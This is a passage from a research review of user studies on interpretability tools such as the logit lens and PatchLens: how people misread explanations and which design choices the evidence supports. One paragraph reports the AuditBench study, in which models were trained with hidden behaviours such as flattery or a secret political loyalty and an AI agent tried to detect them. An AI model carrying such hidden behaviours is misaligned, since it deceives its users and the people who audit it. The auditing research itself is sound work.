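The closest evidence on misreading comes from other kinds of interpretability tools. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools that show how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as setting the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. One saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly.

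On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the study, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw displays with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

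Other research suggests that a clear display doesn't stop people from misreading it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that people read things into explanations that weren't there, and did so more often when the explanation was easy to understand. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged the same model from different explanations. Misleading explanations led them to trust it, but they found it untrustworthy when they saw how it really worked.

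None of these studies used a lens, and their displays were mostly charts and numbers. A lens shows ordinary words, which are easier to read and probably easier to turn into a story. An auditor who sees "fake" in a middle layer may feel no need for further explanation.

### Researchers and auditors

Literature searches found no study of researchers or auditors working with a lens tool. User studies are uncommon in explainability research generally. *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability papers, found user studies in about 11% of those at three large machine-learning conferences and about 20% of those at a leading language-processing conference. *ConceptViz* (2025) includes a fairly similar study, in which 12 computer science students with experience in language-model research explored the features of sparse autoencoders rather than using a lens tool.

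In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate them. The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which made the model continue many different texts. The logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

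The agent received lens readouts from only 50 generic prompts at a single layer, while a person can explore much more with an interactive grid. Still, the reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give for why promising tools failed would apply to people too. Agents didn't use a tool enough, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or didn't turn what they saw into a hypothesis.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe internal states, none of them a lens, didn't improve the predictions. The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other, which is also missing from a list of top tokens.

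### Which design choices have support

Guided prompts are supported by the best evidence. Pilot users got lost without guidance, and nearly half of each group in the randomized study mentioned guidance or step-by-step instruction as helpful. Cho and colleagues added guided cards to Transformer Explainer after earlier users asked where to start, and the cards became its highest-rated feature. Nobody has compared the same tool with and without guidance, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

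The case for stating a method's limits next to its result is more indirect. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, but few could describe the displays accurately afterwards, so a warning on a separate page probably isn't enough. A lens tool could include a note beside each readout that later layers may ignore the word shown. Lincroft and colleagues consider this placement a requirement and admit that PatchLens only partly meets it. No study has tested whether such a note changes what users conclude.

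Teaching few technical terms also looks sensible, since PatchLens users rarely complained about jargon. The designers relied on their own judgment for the direction of the grid, the arrows, the shaded cone, the density and the restriction to one patch at a time. The randomized study changed these features together with the model, the tutorial and the subject, so it can't show the effect of any one of them.

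It helps when teachers explain predictions at every position before opening the grid, supply checked prompts, and have students change the content of a working prompt before inventing a new kind of prompt. Lincroft and colleagues also suggest teaching the architecture before patching, but nobody has tried this in a controlled study.

It is less clear whether such lessons change how people use chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. In Puppart and Aru (2025), a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails didn't stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. In Clerc and colleagues (2026), a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging the answers.
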